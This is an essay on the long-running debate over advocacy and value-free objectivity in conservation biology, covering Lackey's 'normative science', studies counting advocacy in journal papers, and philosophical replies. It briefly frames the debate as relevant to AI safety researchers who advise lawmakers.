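# Advocacy and objectivity in conservation science, and what the dispute means for AI safety researchers

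## What are conservation scientists arguing about?

Conservation biology studies how species and ecosystems decline under human pressure and how people can keep them from disappearing. It took shape in the 1980s, and the Society for Conservation Biology, an international body of scientists and practitioners, was founded in 1985. Since the 1990s, conservation scientists have argued in print about whether someone who studies a threatened species should also recommend what governments do about it, a dispute they usually call the advocacy debate.

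Some conservation scientists think they should supply facts and forecasts and keep their policy preferences out of the science, because a hidden preference corrupts it. Others believe scientists are citizens first and have a duty to argue openly for policies they think right. A third group favours what the political scientist Roger Pielke calls the "honest broker", an expert who sets out the options and lets someone else choose. AI safety researchers face the same choice because they also do their research to prevent harm, in their case serious harm from advanced AI systems, and lawmakers ask them both what the systems can do and what the law should require.

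### A science with a goal

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, which became the field's founding statement, the biologist Michael Soulé (1985) wrote that the field's goal is "to provide principles and tools for preserving biological diversity", meaning the variety of living things. Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) still described the field by that goal in *A Mission-Driven Discipline*. Such a goal is unusual in a science, since a geologist, for example, can study granite without having a view on whether it should be preserved.

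Soulé called conservation biology a "crisis discipline", in which people have to act before they know all the facts, and compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology. His example was western New Guinea, where rapid logging and resettlement led the Indonesian government to set up a system of national parks in a hurry. No biologist had visited two of the largest recommended areas. Biologists only thought it likely that these areas held species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed the guess. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor changes to them. If biologists had waited for a proper survey before advising anyone, they would probably have been too late.

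So giving advice was part of the job from the start. Soulé also listed the values behind the advice, which he called normative postulates: that the diversity of organisms is good, that ecological complexity is good, that evolution is good, and that living diversity has value in itself, regardless of its use to people. He wrote that the first "cannot be tested or proven", and added that even if someone showed that losing species turns land into desert, it would not follow that the desert is bad.

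This is why advocacy is a standing problem for the field. A biologist who accepts Soulé's postulates and finds that a species is declining has an opinion about policy almost at once, and that opinion comes only partly from her data. Someone who rejects the postulates may reasonably wonder whether they influenced the data as well. Defenders of the field compare it to medicine. *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, a recollection on the Society for Conservation Biology's website, concedes that a "mission-driven" science disturbed many people but calls the parallel with medicine self-evident. The parallel is good but limited, because nearly everyone wants patients to recover and there is no comparable agreement about what a forest should be like. Loggers, birdwatchers and the people who live there may each want something different.

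### "Is", "ought" and the value-free ideal

Much of the debate rests on the distinction between what is the case and what ought to be done. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is famous for the view that nobody can derive statements of moral obligation from statements of fact alone (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *David Hume*).

Robert Lackey, then a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, brought the distinction into conservation with an imaginary bird. Lackey (2007), in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, supposed that the bird lives in one small region and that its population is falling by 5% a year. That is an "is" statement. So is the forecast that, at this rate, half the birds will be gone in about fourteen years, since facts about the future are still facts. "We should reverse the decline" is an "ought" statement, and to reach it from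 the numbers one needs a further premise, for example:

1. The population is falling by 5% a year, and protecting the forest would stop the fall.
2. People ought to prevent a bird's extinction when the cost is no greater than this.
3. So people ought to protect the forest.

Fieldwork can support the first line but not the second, which involves a judgement about how much a bird is worth compared with, say, timber jobs. Lackey argues that biologists have no special authority over that judgement.

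A related idea is the ideal of value-free science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) describes objectivity as the idea that value commitments and personal interests, among other things, do not or should not influence the claims, methods and results of science. IAI's *Bias in science can and must be exposed* points out that defenders and critics of the value-free ideal agree that values influence which questions scientists ask and what technologies come out of the answers. They disagree about the role of values when a scientist decides whether the evidence is good enough to accept a claim. Under the value-free ideal, a biologist may study a bird because she loves it, but that love must not influence her decision about whether its population is falling.

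Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that giving up the ideal of value-free science would be good for science, because scientists could then openly discuss the considerations that already enter their judgements. But people can oppose advocacy without believing in value-free science. Lackey grants that science is a human enterprise and reflects the values of the people who do it; he objects specifically to policy preferences.

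### What counts as advocacy

Conservation scientists disagree partly about what "advocacy" means. The textbook definition, in Open Education Alberta's *The Role of Conservation Practitioners*, is close to ordinary usage, in which to advocate is to support or argue publicly for a cause, an idea or a policy. The people in the debate mostly mean something else by it, and their definitions differ.

Lackey defines policy advocacy as "active, covert, or inadvertent support of a particular policy or class of policies". Under this definition, a scientist can advocate without intending to, for example by writing that logging "degraded" a habitat rather than "changed" it. Lackey does not count working out the consequences of each option as advocacy. He calls this policy analysis, and if officials ask what removing a dam would do to salmon, he thinks scientists should tell them. *Policy Advocacy and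 Science* (Scott et al., 2007), which Lackey co-wrote, used his definition to look for advocacy in published research.

In *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (2009), the philosopher Michael Nelson and the ecologist John Vucetich define advocacy as "promoting, developing, or assessing policy positions", which goes beyond doing research and reporting it mainly to other scientists. They describe this as similar to Lackey's definition, but it is much broader, because "assessing" includes the policy analysis that Lackey leaves out. They include assessment because it routinely helps or hurts the policy being assessed, even when the assessor is unaware of it. Later they suggest that supplying policy-related facts is a kind of advocacy too, since someone has to select and interpret the facts. If that is right, scientists who talk to officials can hardly avoid advocacy, which is one of the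 essay's main conclusions. A reader who prefers Lackey's definition could fairly reply that this conclusion depends partly on how broadly Nelson and Vucetich define advocacy.

The broadest account comes from two biologists at the University of Nevada, Reno. Brussard and Tull (2007), in *Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, distinguish:

- *Professional advocacy*: informing policy makers, managers and the public about issues within one's expertise.
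- *Advocacy for science*: explaining how science works and how uncertain it is, and trying to stop officials from ignoring inconvenient results.
- *Advocacy for ecosystem services*: telling people what nature does for the economy. One of their examples is the bats that eat a cotton pest in Texas, a service worth $741,000 a year in the area that researchers studied.
- *Advocacy for the natural world*: getting children outdoors, and defending field courses against university administrators.

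Brussard and Tull's first example of professional advocacy is very mild, and many scientists would see it as just sharing a paper. A study had found that most low-elevation populations of pikas, small mountain relatives of the rabbit, had vanished from the Great Basin, and that climate-related variables best predicted the losses. Brussard and Tull gave reprints to agency heads at a meeting, and the Nevada Department of Wildlife put the findings into its 2005 conservation plan. Their second example goes further. While negotiating for the US Fish and Wildlife Service over a rare butterfly, they told Nevada's transport department that federal highway money should help conserve it, and made clear that this was their opinion and not a finding.

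Whether a scientist counts as an advocate can depend on the definition used. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to end logging in the forest where Lackey's bird lives, and it calls a biologist to testify. She says only that the bird's population is falling by 5% a year. This isn't advocacy by Lackey's definition, but it is by Brussard and Tull's, because she has informed policy makers about something in her field. Nelson and Vucetich's opening definition seems to exclude her testimony, since she has assessed no policy, but their later remark about policy-related facts includes it.

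Then a legislator asks what will happen to the bird with and without the bill, and the scientist gives a forecast for each case. She is now clearly an advocate in Nelson and Vucetich's sense, but for Lackey she is still doing what a scientist should. If she calls the logged parts of the forest "degraded", she also becomes an advocate in Lackey's sense, probably without noticing. If she urges the legislators to pass the bill, everyone agrees that she is an advocate.

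The rule "scientists should not advocate" could therefore mean either that she must not recommend the bill or that she must not answer the legislator's question. People who endorse one version may be appalled by the other.

Working conservationists disagree about what "advocacy" means as much as the theorists do. Parsons (2016), in *"Advocacy" and "Activism" Are Not Dirty Words*, describes a survey by Crawford and colleagues in which undergraduates often thought that merely accepting government research money was a form of advocacy. Students and staff of campaigning organisations were inclined to include conference talks and even peer-reviewed papers. University faculty and government officials defined it more narrowly, as activities such as writing to Congress about a policy. All the groups generally agreed that scientists should engage in advocacy, but they agreed on less than this suggests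 because they meant different things by the word.

### Whether, with what qualities, and by what means

Nelson and Vucetich also complain that most writers conflate three questions about advocacy. The first is whether scientists should advocate at all, in principle. The second is what general qualities their advocacy should have if they do, and the third is how, specifically, they should go about it. For the biologist at the hearing, the first question is whether she may take a side on the bill. The second might be whether she has to state her value premises openly. The third covers practical matters, such as whether she testifies, signs a petition or writes for a newspaper. They find that most of the literature focuses on these practical matters and pays too little attention to the other two questions.

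Nelson and Vucetich find several authors arguing on both sides. Their best example is a 1995 article in which Sparrowe, a wildlife biologist, warned that nobody can be an objective voice for science and a strident lobbyist at the same time, then closed by urging his readers to help get a wildlife funding initiative passed. A more common mistake is to argue that scientists should stay out of policy because some scientist-advocates exaggerate. Nelson and Vucetich reply that, by the same reasoning, we should give up science because some scientists cheat. Exaggeration is a reason to advocate honestly, but it doesn't settle whether scientists should advocate at all.

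That seems logically right, but in practice the questions are less separate than Nelson and Vucetich make them. Someone could consistently accept that honest, careful advocacy is fine in principle and still think the profession would do better with a general norm against advocacy, because they believe scientists rarely manage the honest, careful kind or outsiders are bad at recognising it. Whether they are correct depends on evidence about how scientists and their audiences behave.

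### A century of the same quarrel

The argument is much older than conservation biology. In 1914 the zoologist William Temple Hornaday complained, as quoted by Nelson and Vucetich, that 90 percent of America's zoologists kept to their desk work and did nothing "in defense of wild life". Ecologists formed the Ecological Society of America in 1915. Two years later the society set up a committee to preserve natural areas, led by Victor Shelford, the society's first president, and instructed it to "initiate and carry out" action.

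Shelford took the instructions literally. According to the society's own history, Miyanishi (2014), in *ESA's Third Decade*, by 1936 he was leading a fight against a bill to open Glacier Bay National Monument to mining, meeting the Park Service in Washington and mailing hundreds of letters to organisations that might protest. Some members thought a scientific society had no business doing this. Shelford circulated a questionnaire, without the society's approval, and most of those who answered it took his side. But in a mail ballot in 1945 the members voted 213 to 115 for a by-law that let the committee give "information and advice" to people seeking legislation and barred it from direct action to influence legislation itself. (By Brussard and Tull's definition, then, the society banned one kind of advocacy and kept another.)

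The losing side left and formed the Ecologists' Union. Dexter (1978), who was its secretary-treasurer for three years, recounts in *History of the Ecologists' Union* how Shelford organised it in 1946 to carry on the preservation committees' work. In 1950 it renamed itself The Nature Conservancy, and it soon became the country's leading body for protecting natural areas. The parent society hardened its position in 1955, when its revised constitution stated that lobbying was not among its objectives. Miyanishi (2014), in *ESA's Fourth Decade*, leaves open how far concern for scientists' credibility motivated this, and how far the rules on tax-deductible donations did.

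The founding of conservation biology in the 1980s reopened the matter within a field whose whole purpose was preservation. In 1996 the journal *Conservation Biology* published an article by Barry and Oelschlaeger on the field's values, with several responses. They disputed whether anyone can do this kind of science without value judgements. In early 2007 the same journal published the papers by Lackey, Brussard and Tull, and Scott et al., along with Reed Noss's defence of values. Chan (2008) proposed a compromise in which scientists may advocate for science but should not tell society how to trade one value against another. Nelson and Vucetich published their review in 2009.

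The dispute was still unsettled in 2016, when Garrard et al., in *Beyond advocacy*, objected to the slogan that advocacy is about values and science is not, which they called a false dichotomy. In the 2020s the dispute has also extended to the field's technical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Conservation Biology* (2016, revised June 2025) describes a disagreement over "ecological integrity", a term for ecosystems in something like their natural state. Rohwer and Marris argued in 2021 that the concept is a poor guide for science and conservation. One difficulty is choosing a baseline. Some would restore North American landscapes to their condition before 1492, but by then people had been altering those landscapes with fire for 13,000 years. Karr, Larson and Chu defended the concept in 2022. The encyclopedia entry still lists among the field's open questions whether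 conservation biologists should advocate for its values.

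## What is "normative science", and how common is it?

Early in 2004, Robert Lackey told a meeting of fisheries scientists in Salt Lake City that they risked making their own science marginal. He thought too many of them were presenting policy preferences to officials as scientific information. In *Normative Science*, a printed synopsis of the talk, Lackey (2004) called this "potentially an insidious kind of scientific corruption". He developed the argument further in his 2007 essay with the imaginary bird.

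Lackey defines normative science as science that people develop, present or interpret "based on an assumed, usually unstated, preference for a particular policy" or class of policies. Such a preference can affect the work at several points. Suppose a biologist studies a lake that anglers have stocked with foreign trout. If she measures diversity by counting only native species, her data reflect a policy preference, because Lackey regards leaving out introduced species as a policy choice (except in truly basic research). She could also count every species but express the preference in her wording, by writing that the trout "degraded" the lake.

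Lackey calls the use of normative science "stealth policy advocacy". In a later essay for Oregon State University's magazine *Terra*, he explains that he says "stealth" because the average reader is unlikely to notice the advocacy. The charge is hard to answer because his definition of advocacy includes inadvertent advocacy. If the biologist sincerely protests that she was only describing the lake, Lackey can agree that she is sincere and still think she was advocating.

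### From the bird to the dams

Lackey applies the reasoning from his imaginary bird example to a real case, the salmon of the Pacific Northwest. Many dams there measurably affect the salmon, and there is a much-debated proposal to remove or breach some of them. Scientists can estimate with some confidence what will happen to the fish if a particular dam stays or goes. But Lackey denies that even a catastrophic forecast for the salmon implies that the dam should be removed. That decision requires weighing the salmon against flood protection, irrigated farming and electricity, which he leaves to the public and its decision-makers.

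His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Choosing a policy means ranking its possible outcomes, which science alone can't do.
2. A scientist who conveys a ranking in scientific language has therefore added something that the science didn't supply.
3. Officials and the public often can't see the addition, so they give it the same authority as the data.
4. In time people come to see scientists as one more interest group, and they stop trusting the data too.

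The first two steps are about logic, and most of Lackey's opponents could accept them. The last two are predictions about how audiences behave, and Lackey supports them mostly with his own experience of policy disputes. Someone could accept the logic and still doubt that a word like "degraded" misleads a legislator or makes anyone trust scientists less.

Lackey also thinks normative science makes political disputes worse. Decision-makers often dislike saying openly that they prefer cheap electricity to salmon, or the reverse, so they argue about fish counts instead. He advises scientists to push decision-makers back to the disagreement over values. He sees the problem on all sides of politics, among libertarians as much as greens.

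### "Degraded" and "healthy"

Much of Lackey's practical advice is about vocabulary. He says scientists reporting findings should avoid "degradation", "improvement", "good" and "poor", and the *Terra* essay adds "impact" and "alien invasive". He accepts "change", "alteration", "increase" and "decrease". He argues that the words to avoid presuppose a state that the ecosystem is meant to be in. Clear-cutting a forest makes it worse for spotted owls and red tree voles and better for white-crowned sparrows and black-tailed deer. A scientist who writes only that logging "degraded the habitat" implicitly puts the owls and voles ahead of the sparrows and deer.

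Lackey anticipates the reply that "degraded" is harmless if the scientist defines and measures it. He asks why anyone would choose that word except to convey that one condition is preferable. One innocent reason is that the word is short, and readers of a paper about spotted owls know it means "worse for spotted owls". The problem comes when someone copies the sentence into a briefing for county commissioners, who haven't read the rest of the paper.

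Lackey is harsher about "ecosystem health". Everyone has an idea of what a healthy person is, so people feel they know what a healthy forest is too, and they tend to picture something untouched. The metaphor also suggests that ecologists should be in charge of a sick ecosystem, as doctors are of a sick person, which turns a question about what people want from the land into one for experts. Lackey's counterexample is a malarial swamp that farmers turn into a rice paddy. Either could count as healthy, depending on what you value. He also asks whether the standard should be the ecosystem as it was a thousand years ago, just before 1492, or at the end of last week. Scientists can work out the consequences of choosing each date, but they can't determine from the data which one to choose.

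This argument is strongest where people's interests conflict, as they do over the swamp. It is weaker for a lake so full of sewage that the fish die and nobody can swim in it, because almost everyone would call that lake unhealthy. Lackey could reply that people agree about the lake because they share the relevant values, and that ecologists still haven't discovered anything called health. That seems right, but when people share those values, calling the lake unhealthy does little harm.

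Lackey says there is no accepted list of the preferences hidden in ecological science, but that these are common:

- Extinctions caused by humans are bad and people should avoid them.
- Unaltered ecosystems are better than altered ones.
- It is undesirable to make ecosystems less complex.
- Natural evolution is good and human intervention is not.
- More biological diversity is better than less.
- Native species are better than non-native ones.

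He considers each of these a valid policy preference, and the opposite of each a valid one too. None follows from science.

The list looks a lot like Soulé's normative postulates, so Soulé defined the field partly by beliefs that Lackey regards as contaminating the science. But Soulé stated his postulates openly, and Lackey is worried about papers that rely on them without saying so. A county commissioner who reads that a wetland is "degraded" won't know that Soulé published the field's values decades ago.

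### What Lackey allows

Lackey thinks scientists are obliged to take part in policy, especially when the public has paid for their research, and that publishing in scholarly journals isn't enough. He thinks they should correct people who misuse their findings and be "brutally honest" about whether each policy option is feasible. He says the most useful thing they can offer is often an estimate of each option's chance of achieving the stated goal.

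That last permission is broad. If a committee has announced that it wants to save a salmon run, a biologist can tell it that one plan has a 20% chance of success and another has a 70% chance. She comes close to recommending the second plan, but Lackey has no objection because the committee supplied the goal.

His position on open advocacy is less clear. Near the start of the 2007 essay he writes that for scientists to advocate their policy preferences "is not appropriate". At the end he tells scientists who choose to advocate to make clear to everyone that they have left the scientific role, and to remember that their values count for no more than anyone else's. The natural way to reconcile these statements is to apply the first only to scientists speaking as scientists. This reading fits the 2004 talk, in which he urges scientists to "know and announce" when they step outside that role.

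In 2000, T. J. Mills made a stronger claim in a *Northwest Science* article titled *Position Advocacy by Scientists Risks Scientific Credibility and May Be Unethical*. Lackey cites Mills when he argues that anyone who tries to both supply policy-neutral science and advocate for a policy has a conflict of interest, and that combining the roles is potentially unethical "if not carefully communicated". Lackey compares scientists with stock analysts who work for brokerage firms and medical experts who testify in malpractice trials. An analyst may be honest and even right about a share, but the client would still like to know that the firm earns money when he buys it.

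On this version of the argument, the ethical fault is mainly concealment. If a biologist tells the committee that she wants the dam removed and then gives her forecast, she still has an interest in the outcome, but the committee can allow for it. Showing that open advocacy is also unethical would require a further argument, for example that officials can't adjust for a bias they know about.

### Counting advocacy in 270 papers

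In 2004, Lackey based his claim that normative science was common on what he had seen and heard at work. He and nine colleagues, most of them at the University of Idaho, then tried to measure it. Their paper, *Policy Advocacy in Science* (Scott, Rachlow and colleagues, 2007), gives a dispute about a mouse as an example of what was at stake. A 2005 study had questioned whether Preble's meadow jumping mouse was a distinct subspecies. If it wasn't, it might lose its protection under the US Endangered Species Act, which could affect building on valuable land. One response in *Animal Conservation* was titled "Advocacy dressed up as science", and the next article was titled "Advocacy dressed up as scientific critique".

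The team took 45 research papers published from 2000 to 2004 from each of six leading journals, which covered conservation biology, applied ecology, forestry, rangeland, wildlife and fisheries. They left out reviews, editorials and essays, where one would expect opinions. Eight people read the papers, with three reading each paper independently. They marked every paragraph of the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusions for normative or value-laden language and for a stated preference for some policy or way of managing land or wildlife.

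| | Normative language | Stated policy preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that contained it | 94% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's paragraphs | 35% | 8% |
| Share of paragraphs in *Conservation Biology* | 58% | 25% |
| Share of paragraphs in conclusions, all journals | 56% | 31% |

For normative language, a paper counted towards the 94% if at least two of its three readers found some. (The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the second. They seem to be estimates from a statistical model that gives short sections as much weight as long ones, so they are better for comparing journals and sections than as raw frequencies.)

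*Conservation Biology* scored highest on both measures. The other five journals didn't differ significantly from one another on normative language. The lowest, the *Journal of Range Management*, had it in 35% of paragraphs. Abstracts had nearly as much normative language as conclusions, at 51%. This matters for Lackey's worry about officials, because a busy official who opens a paper will probably read the abstract and the conclusions.

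Scott and colleagues also show how to remove a policy preference from a sentence. One paper said, in effect, that reserve managers need to keep exotic species out to minimise harm to natural communities. The neutral version is that *if* people want to minimise the effects of exotic species in reserves, managers should concentrate on keeping them out. Another paper found that artificial pools act as "ecological traps" for breeding amphibians in most years, and concluded that people should avoid making them or should give them adequate size, depth and shade. In the rewrite, the pools are still traps, and people *can* avoid this by not making them or by designing them better.

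The conditional form lets a reader who doesn't share the goal see exactly where he disagrees. A rancher who wants a shallow pond for his cattle can accept everything in the second version and build the pond anyway. But the rewriting doesn't remove the preference entirely. The neutral sentence about the pools still contains "traps" and "adequate", which look at least as value-laden as some of the words the readers marked. The choice of which goal to give advice about also reflects a preference, since researchers rarely publish advice on how to have fewer frogs.

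### How good is the measure?

The 94% figure depends heavily on what the readers counted as normative language. Their examples include "massive degradation" and "great conservation interest", which seem to express a view about what is desirable. But they also include "detrimental", "favorable conditions" and "suffered from lower nesting success". Biologists measure nesting success by counting chicks, and the only evaluative word in that last phrase is "suffered". "Favorable" often just means favourable to something, and a plant pathologist can write that a wet spring is favourable to potato blight without wanting the blight to spread.

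The measure is also very sensitive, because one phrase can put a paper among the 94%. If each of a paper's twenty paragraphs has a one-in-ten chance of containing a word on the readers' list, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The average share of paragraphs is more informative, and so is the 55% of papers that stated a policy preference, because a stated preference is easier to recognise than a loaded word. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of advocacy they found partly reflects their fairly strict standards.

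The readers also differed a great deal. Some regularly found more advocacy than others, even though they all worked from written criteria, had agreed in advance on words to look for, and had practised on other papers. The comparison between journals is more reliable than the totals, because five of the eight readers separately found significantly more normative language in *Conservation Biology* than in all the other journals. But Scott and colleagues don't mention hiding the journals' names, so some readers may have found more advocacy in *Conservation Biology* because they expected to.

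The disagreement between readers is a problem for Lackey's rule as well as for the statistics. If trained readers can't agree on which paragraphs are neutral even after discussing them, an author can hardly be sure that their own are neutral.

The study may understate the problem in another respect, because it looked only at wording. Scott and colleagues note that advocacy can also affect which questions scientists ask and where they choose to work, and it might affect refereeing too. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (2015), Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, recalls a paper which found that certain warblers were not declining as people had assumed. He says referees savaged it because they feared it would weaken the case against tropical deforestation. Kareiva had edited major journals for thirty years and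 says he saw this repeatedly. But his account is an anecdote, and he was in a bitter quarrel with much of the field at the time. If he is right, though, bias in refereeing does far more damage than loaded words like "degraded", and counting such words would not detect it.

### What conservation biologists think of it

Scott and colleagues also put 1,000 questionnaires into the registration packs for the Society for Conservation Biology's 2006 meeting in San Jose, and got 305 back. About three-quarters of regular readers of *Conservation Biology* thought that its research articles regularly or occasionally advocated policy preferences. Seventy-two percent of respondents said that scientific journals should publish research papers that advocate policy preferences, and 70% said the same of *Conservation Biology*.

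About 30% of those surveyed responded, and the same meeting included a symposium on advocacy, so these figures may overrepresent people with strong feelings about it. They do fit what Paul Beier, the society's president from 2011 to 2013, wrote on the Endangered Species Coalition's website, which was that "supermajorities" of the society's members had consistently supported activism and advocacy. Many who answered yes in San Jose added conditions, such as that the science must support the policy, or that authors must keep the preference clearly separate from the findings. Lackey asks for something close to the second condition, but Scott and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, since other people might label the authors as advocates anyway.

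Lackey asks whether outsiders can be expected to treat a journal as neutral when the society behind it has declared its policy preferences. The Society for Conservation Biology, which publishes *Conservation Biology*, has done so. Its *Code of Ethics* (2004) gives its mission as developing the means for "the protection, maintenance, and restoration of life on Earth". According to its *2012 Annual Report*, the society that year urged the US government to fine those responsible for the BP oil spill for killing endangered species, and wrote to Brazil's president in defence of forest protections. A logger who loses work because of a paper in the journal can easily find these petitions, and careful refereeing won't reassure him, even though the petitions don't make the paper wrong.

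In the same year, the journal's editor lost her job after she tried "removing advocacy statements from research papers", according to Issues in Science and Technology, which quotes a report in *Science*. The society's annual report lists both an editor-in-chief and an acting one, and mentions a search for a new editor, but doesn't explain the change. The timing doesn't prove that her editing was the reason.

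The argument continued in the journal in 2012, when three of the researchers who had counted advocacy in 2007 joined Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues in writing *Conflation of values and science*, a reply to an article by Reed Noss and others.

### Should scientists give up the words?

Kai Chan, an environmental scientist at the University of British Columbia, agrees with much of this. In *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology* (2008), he accepts that "degradation", "good" and "healthy" convey values, and that there is no objective definition of ecosystem health. He thinks scientists should use such words anyway. He argues that conservation biologists will always prefer some states of an ecosystem to others, so they will always have a conflict of interest and can only choose whether to state it. A biologist who writes "degraded" and explains what she means by it lets readers see her preference,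 which "changed" would hide.

Chan also disputes the step from values to policy. Lackey treats a word that implies a preferred state of nature as support for a class of policies. But policies involve trade-offs, and someone can value a forest highly and still oppose a particular logging ban because of what it would do to a town. An author's use of "degraded" is therefore much better evidence of what she values than of which bill she would vote for. This objection seems correct, and it weakens Lackey's claim that such words are *policy* advocacy, but the words can still do harm. A legislator who hears only that logging degrades the forest has heard one side of the trade-off from a person he takes to be neutral.

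Chan's solution depends on authors explaining their terms. He suggests that they note the value judgement where they define the word and justify their choice of baseline. An innocent use of "degraded" in an owl paper meets this standard only if the writer specifies "degraded for owls" somewhere.

Readers of Lackey's *Terra* essay had much the same argument in the comments. One said that a huge clear-cut above a salmon stream would degrade the stream for salmon, and that saying so is objective. Another replied that the dictionary also defines "degrade" as dragging someone down morally, so people who aren't biologists can hear a judgement in the word. Both can be right, but it is often better to state the specific effect. "The stream will support about half as many young salmon" is more informative to an official than "degraded", and it doesn't imply that anyone should or shouldn't mind. "Changed"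 is also neutral, but it leaves out what the official most needs to know.

### Is "biodiversity" a stealth term?

Conservation biologists could probably manage without "healthy", but "biodiversity" would be much harder to give up because it names what the field exists to protect. *Biodiversity as stealth policy advocacy*, a paper from the University of Guelph for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2022 meeting, makes Lackey's complaint about this word too. It presents survey evidence that practising ecologists and conservation managers use "biodiversity" in two senses. The first is only the variety of units at some level, such as the number of species in a place. The second adds naturalness or integrity, and so includes a value judgement. Which sense a scientist relied on had no clear connection with their subdiscipline, their seniority or even the definition they explicitly preferred.

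Biodiversity can rise in one sense while falling in the other. If settlers introduce a hundred new plant species to an island with a hundred native ones, and no native species dies out, the island's biodiversity has doubled in the first sense. In the second it may well have fallen, because the island is less natural than before. The same problem arises with real data. Issues in Science and Technology describes a study in *Science* of 100 local ecological communities. The researchers expected to find that diversity was falling. They found no systematic loss in the number of species, though the mix of species had changed a good deal. Whether that is good news about biodiversity depends on which sense is meant.

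The Guelph paper mainly warns that the double meaning lets scientists argue for protecting "biodiversity" in the value-laden sense and then, if a critic objects, say they only meant the number of species. It concludes that dropping the value-laden concept would be desirable but impractical. It also argues that people who reject the ideal of value-free science have as much reason as Lackey to object to this tactic, because they want scientists' values in the open, where others can dispute them.

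Barker and Fraser (2023), a philosopher and a biologist at Concordia University in Montreal, examine arguments rather than vocabulary. In *Misrelating values and empirical matters in conservation*, they contend that the arguments in conservation studies are sometimes defective because they relate values to empirical matters in the wrong way. Looking for this error is probably better than looking for loaded words. A paper can avoid every word on Lackey's list and still go straight from "the population is falling" to "managers must act", while another can call a forest "degraded" throughout and still make clear exactly what it would take to disagree.

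## Can conservation science be done without value judgements?

Lackey wants scientists to keep their policy preferences out of their science. Many conservation biologists think this is impossible, since the field exists to save species and they have to make value judgements throughout their work. But the term "value judgement" covers many things. A biologist may value accurate data, love owls, or think that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is too high, and each of these affects her work differently.

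### The 1996 exchange

In June 1996 *Conservation Biology* published *A Science for Survival*, by Dwight Barry and Max Oelschlaeger, together with several replies. Barry and Oelschlaeger (1996) called the field "inescapably normative" and wrote that advocacy for preserving biodiversity is "part of the scientific practice of conservation biology". They worried that if the journal's editors steered the field towards an "objective, value-free" approach, researchers would study species and gene pools more and more closely and do nothing to change society. They thought it misguided to pretend that factual knowledge alone would avert a mass extinction.

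They also argued that being objective includes continually examining the values behind one's research and recommendations. This seems right, and Lackey could accept it, since he too wants hidden preferences made explicit. A biologist who has never asked why she studies owls rather than beetles is less likely to notice how that preference affects her work. The claim that advocacy is part of scientific practice goes much further. Epidemiological research alone doesn't get anyone vaccinated either, but it doesn't follow that epidemiologists must campaign for vaccination, let alone in their research papers.

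The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in her reply, *Throwing Out the Bathwater of Positivism, Keeping the Baby of Objectivity*, that scientists who "treat positions of different merit the same" are biased. (Positivism here means, roughly, the view that science has no room for values.) She credited Aristotle with the idea that objectivity means treating equals the same, rather than treating every position the same. Noss quoted her argument with approval in his 2007 paper *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology*.

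Suppose a timber company's consultant spends a weekend in a forest and reports plenty of owls, while a university team has counted the owls for twenty years and found a decline. A biologist who tells a committee only that "experts disagree" is being neutral but not objective. To be objective, she would have to judge both reports by the same standards and say that the university team's is much better supported.

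The argument is harder to apply to a choice between "save the owls" and "save the sawmill". In *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology*, Chan agrees that scientists should be unabashed when the difference in merit comes from the science, for example when two policies lead to different probabilities of extinction. He regards this as technical interpretation plus advocacy for science, and doesn't think it extends to weighing owls against jobs. Nelson and Vucetich would add that people can have good or bad reasons for a value claim, so the choice between the owls and the sawmill can still be discussed rationally. That's true, but a degree in ecology doesn't make someone better at that discussion than a mill worker.

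C. Richard Tracy and Peter Brussard put science first in their reply, *The Importance of Science in Conservation Biology*. Nelson and Vucetich list it among the papers that oppose advocacy because of the nature of science. Such objections include the claims that science should supply facts, not advice, and that scientists should stay impartial. But eleven years later, Brussard and Tull wrote that conservation biologists do the most good when they study what managers need to know, help inform policy, and keep their data clearly apart from their speculation and opinions.

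The ecologist Earl McCoy, writing in the same issue, imagined a perfect world in which advocates speak in support of something and scientists speak "in support of nothing". He also asked who could object to scientists making practical recommendations. But McCoy did not think ecology was value-free. In the book chapter *Ecological science is value laden*, Shrader-Frechette and McCoy (2010) note that community ecology lacks unambiguous definitions of its basic concepts and a precise general theory that yields specific predictions. Ecologists therefore have to rely a good deal on judgement. Although the two agreed about values in ecology, they sounded very different about advocacy.

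### Which values, and on what grounds?

In *Values, Advocacy and Conservation Biology* (2003), the philosopher Jay Odenbaugh tried to sort out which values were at issue, using a distinction from Helen Longino, another philosopher of science. Constitutive values are the aims that make something a science, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth of scope. Contextual values come from the social and cultural setting in which scientists work. Contextual values can belong to one scientist, as when Noss told an interviewer that looking at a piece of moss sometimes brought him to tears. They can also belong to a whole field, like Soulé's postulates, or to society at large.

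Constitutive values, such as accuracy, are no basis for policy advocacy, because a biologist can want an accurate count of owls without wanting more owls. The values relevant to whether a biologist should support a logging ban are contextual and ethical, so observing that all science, including particle physics, involves values does little to settle that question.

Odenbaugh defines an advocate as a scientist who recommends a course of action based on her evidence and her own values. He sets aside scientists who base their advice only on the public's values, as a doctor recommends a treatment that suits her patient's wishes, because he thinks nobody objects to that. He argues that conservation biologists should be advocates in his sense, but that in journals, at scientific conferences and in policy forums they should defend biodiversity only on instrumental grounds, meaning its benefits to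 people. Ecosystems clean air and water, renew soil, pollinate crops and control pests. If human welfare matters morally and the loss of species threatens these services, people ought to preserve species. Almost everyone accepts the moral premise, so the dispute is about the empirical one, which biologists know how to discuss.

The alternative is to say that species have intrinsic value, or value in themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether they do and why, and biologists often can't defend the idea. In interviews that Odenbaugh quotes from David Takacs's book on biodiversity, David Ehrenfeld said he couldn't prove the value of biological diversity and just believed in it. Jerry Franklin basically agreed that species have intrinsic value but hadn't thought about it much. Odenbaugh fears that if biologists offer such beliefs as a basis for policy, the public will see them as lobbyists.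 He advises against this as a matter of prudence, since he himself thinks ecosystems can have intrinsic value. He is happy for biologists to say so in a classroom or a popular magazine, where the audience expects personal views.

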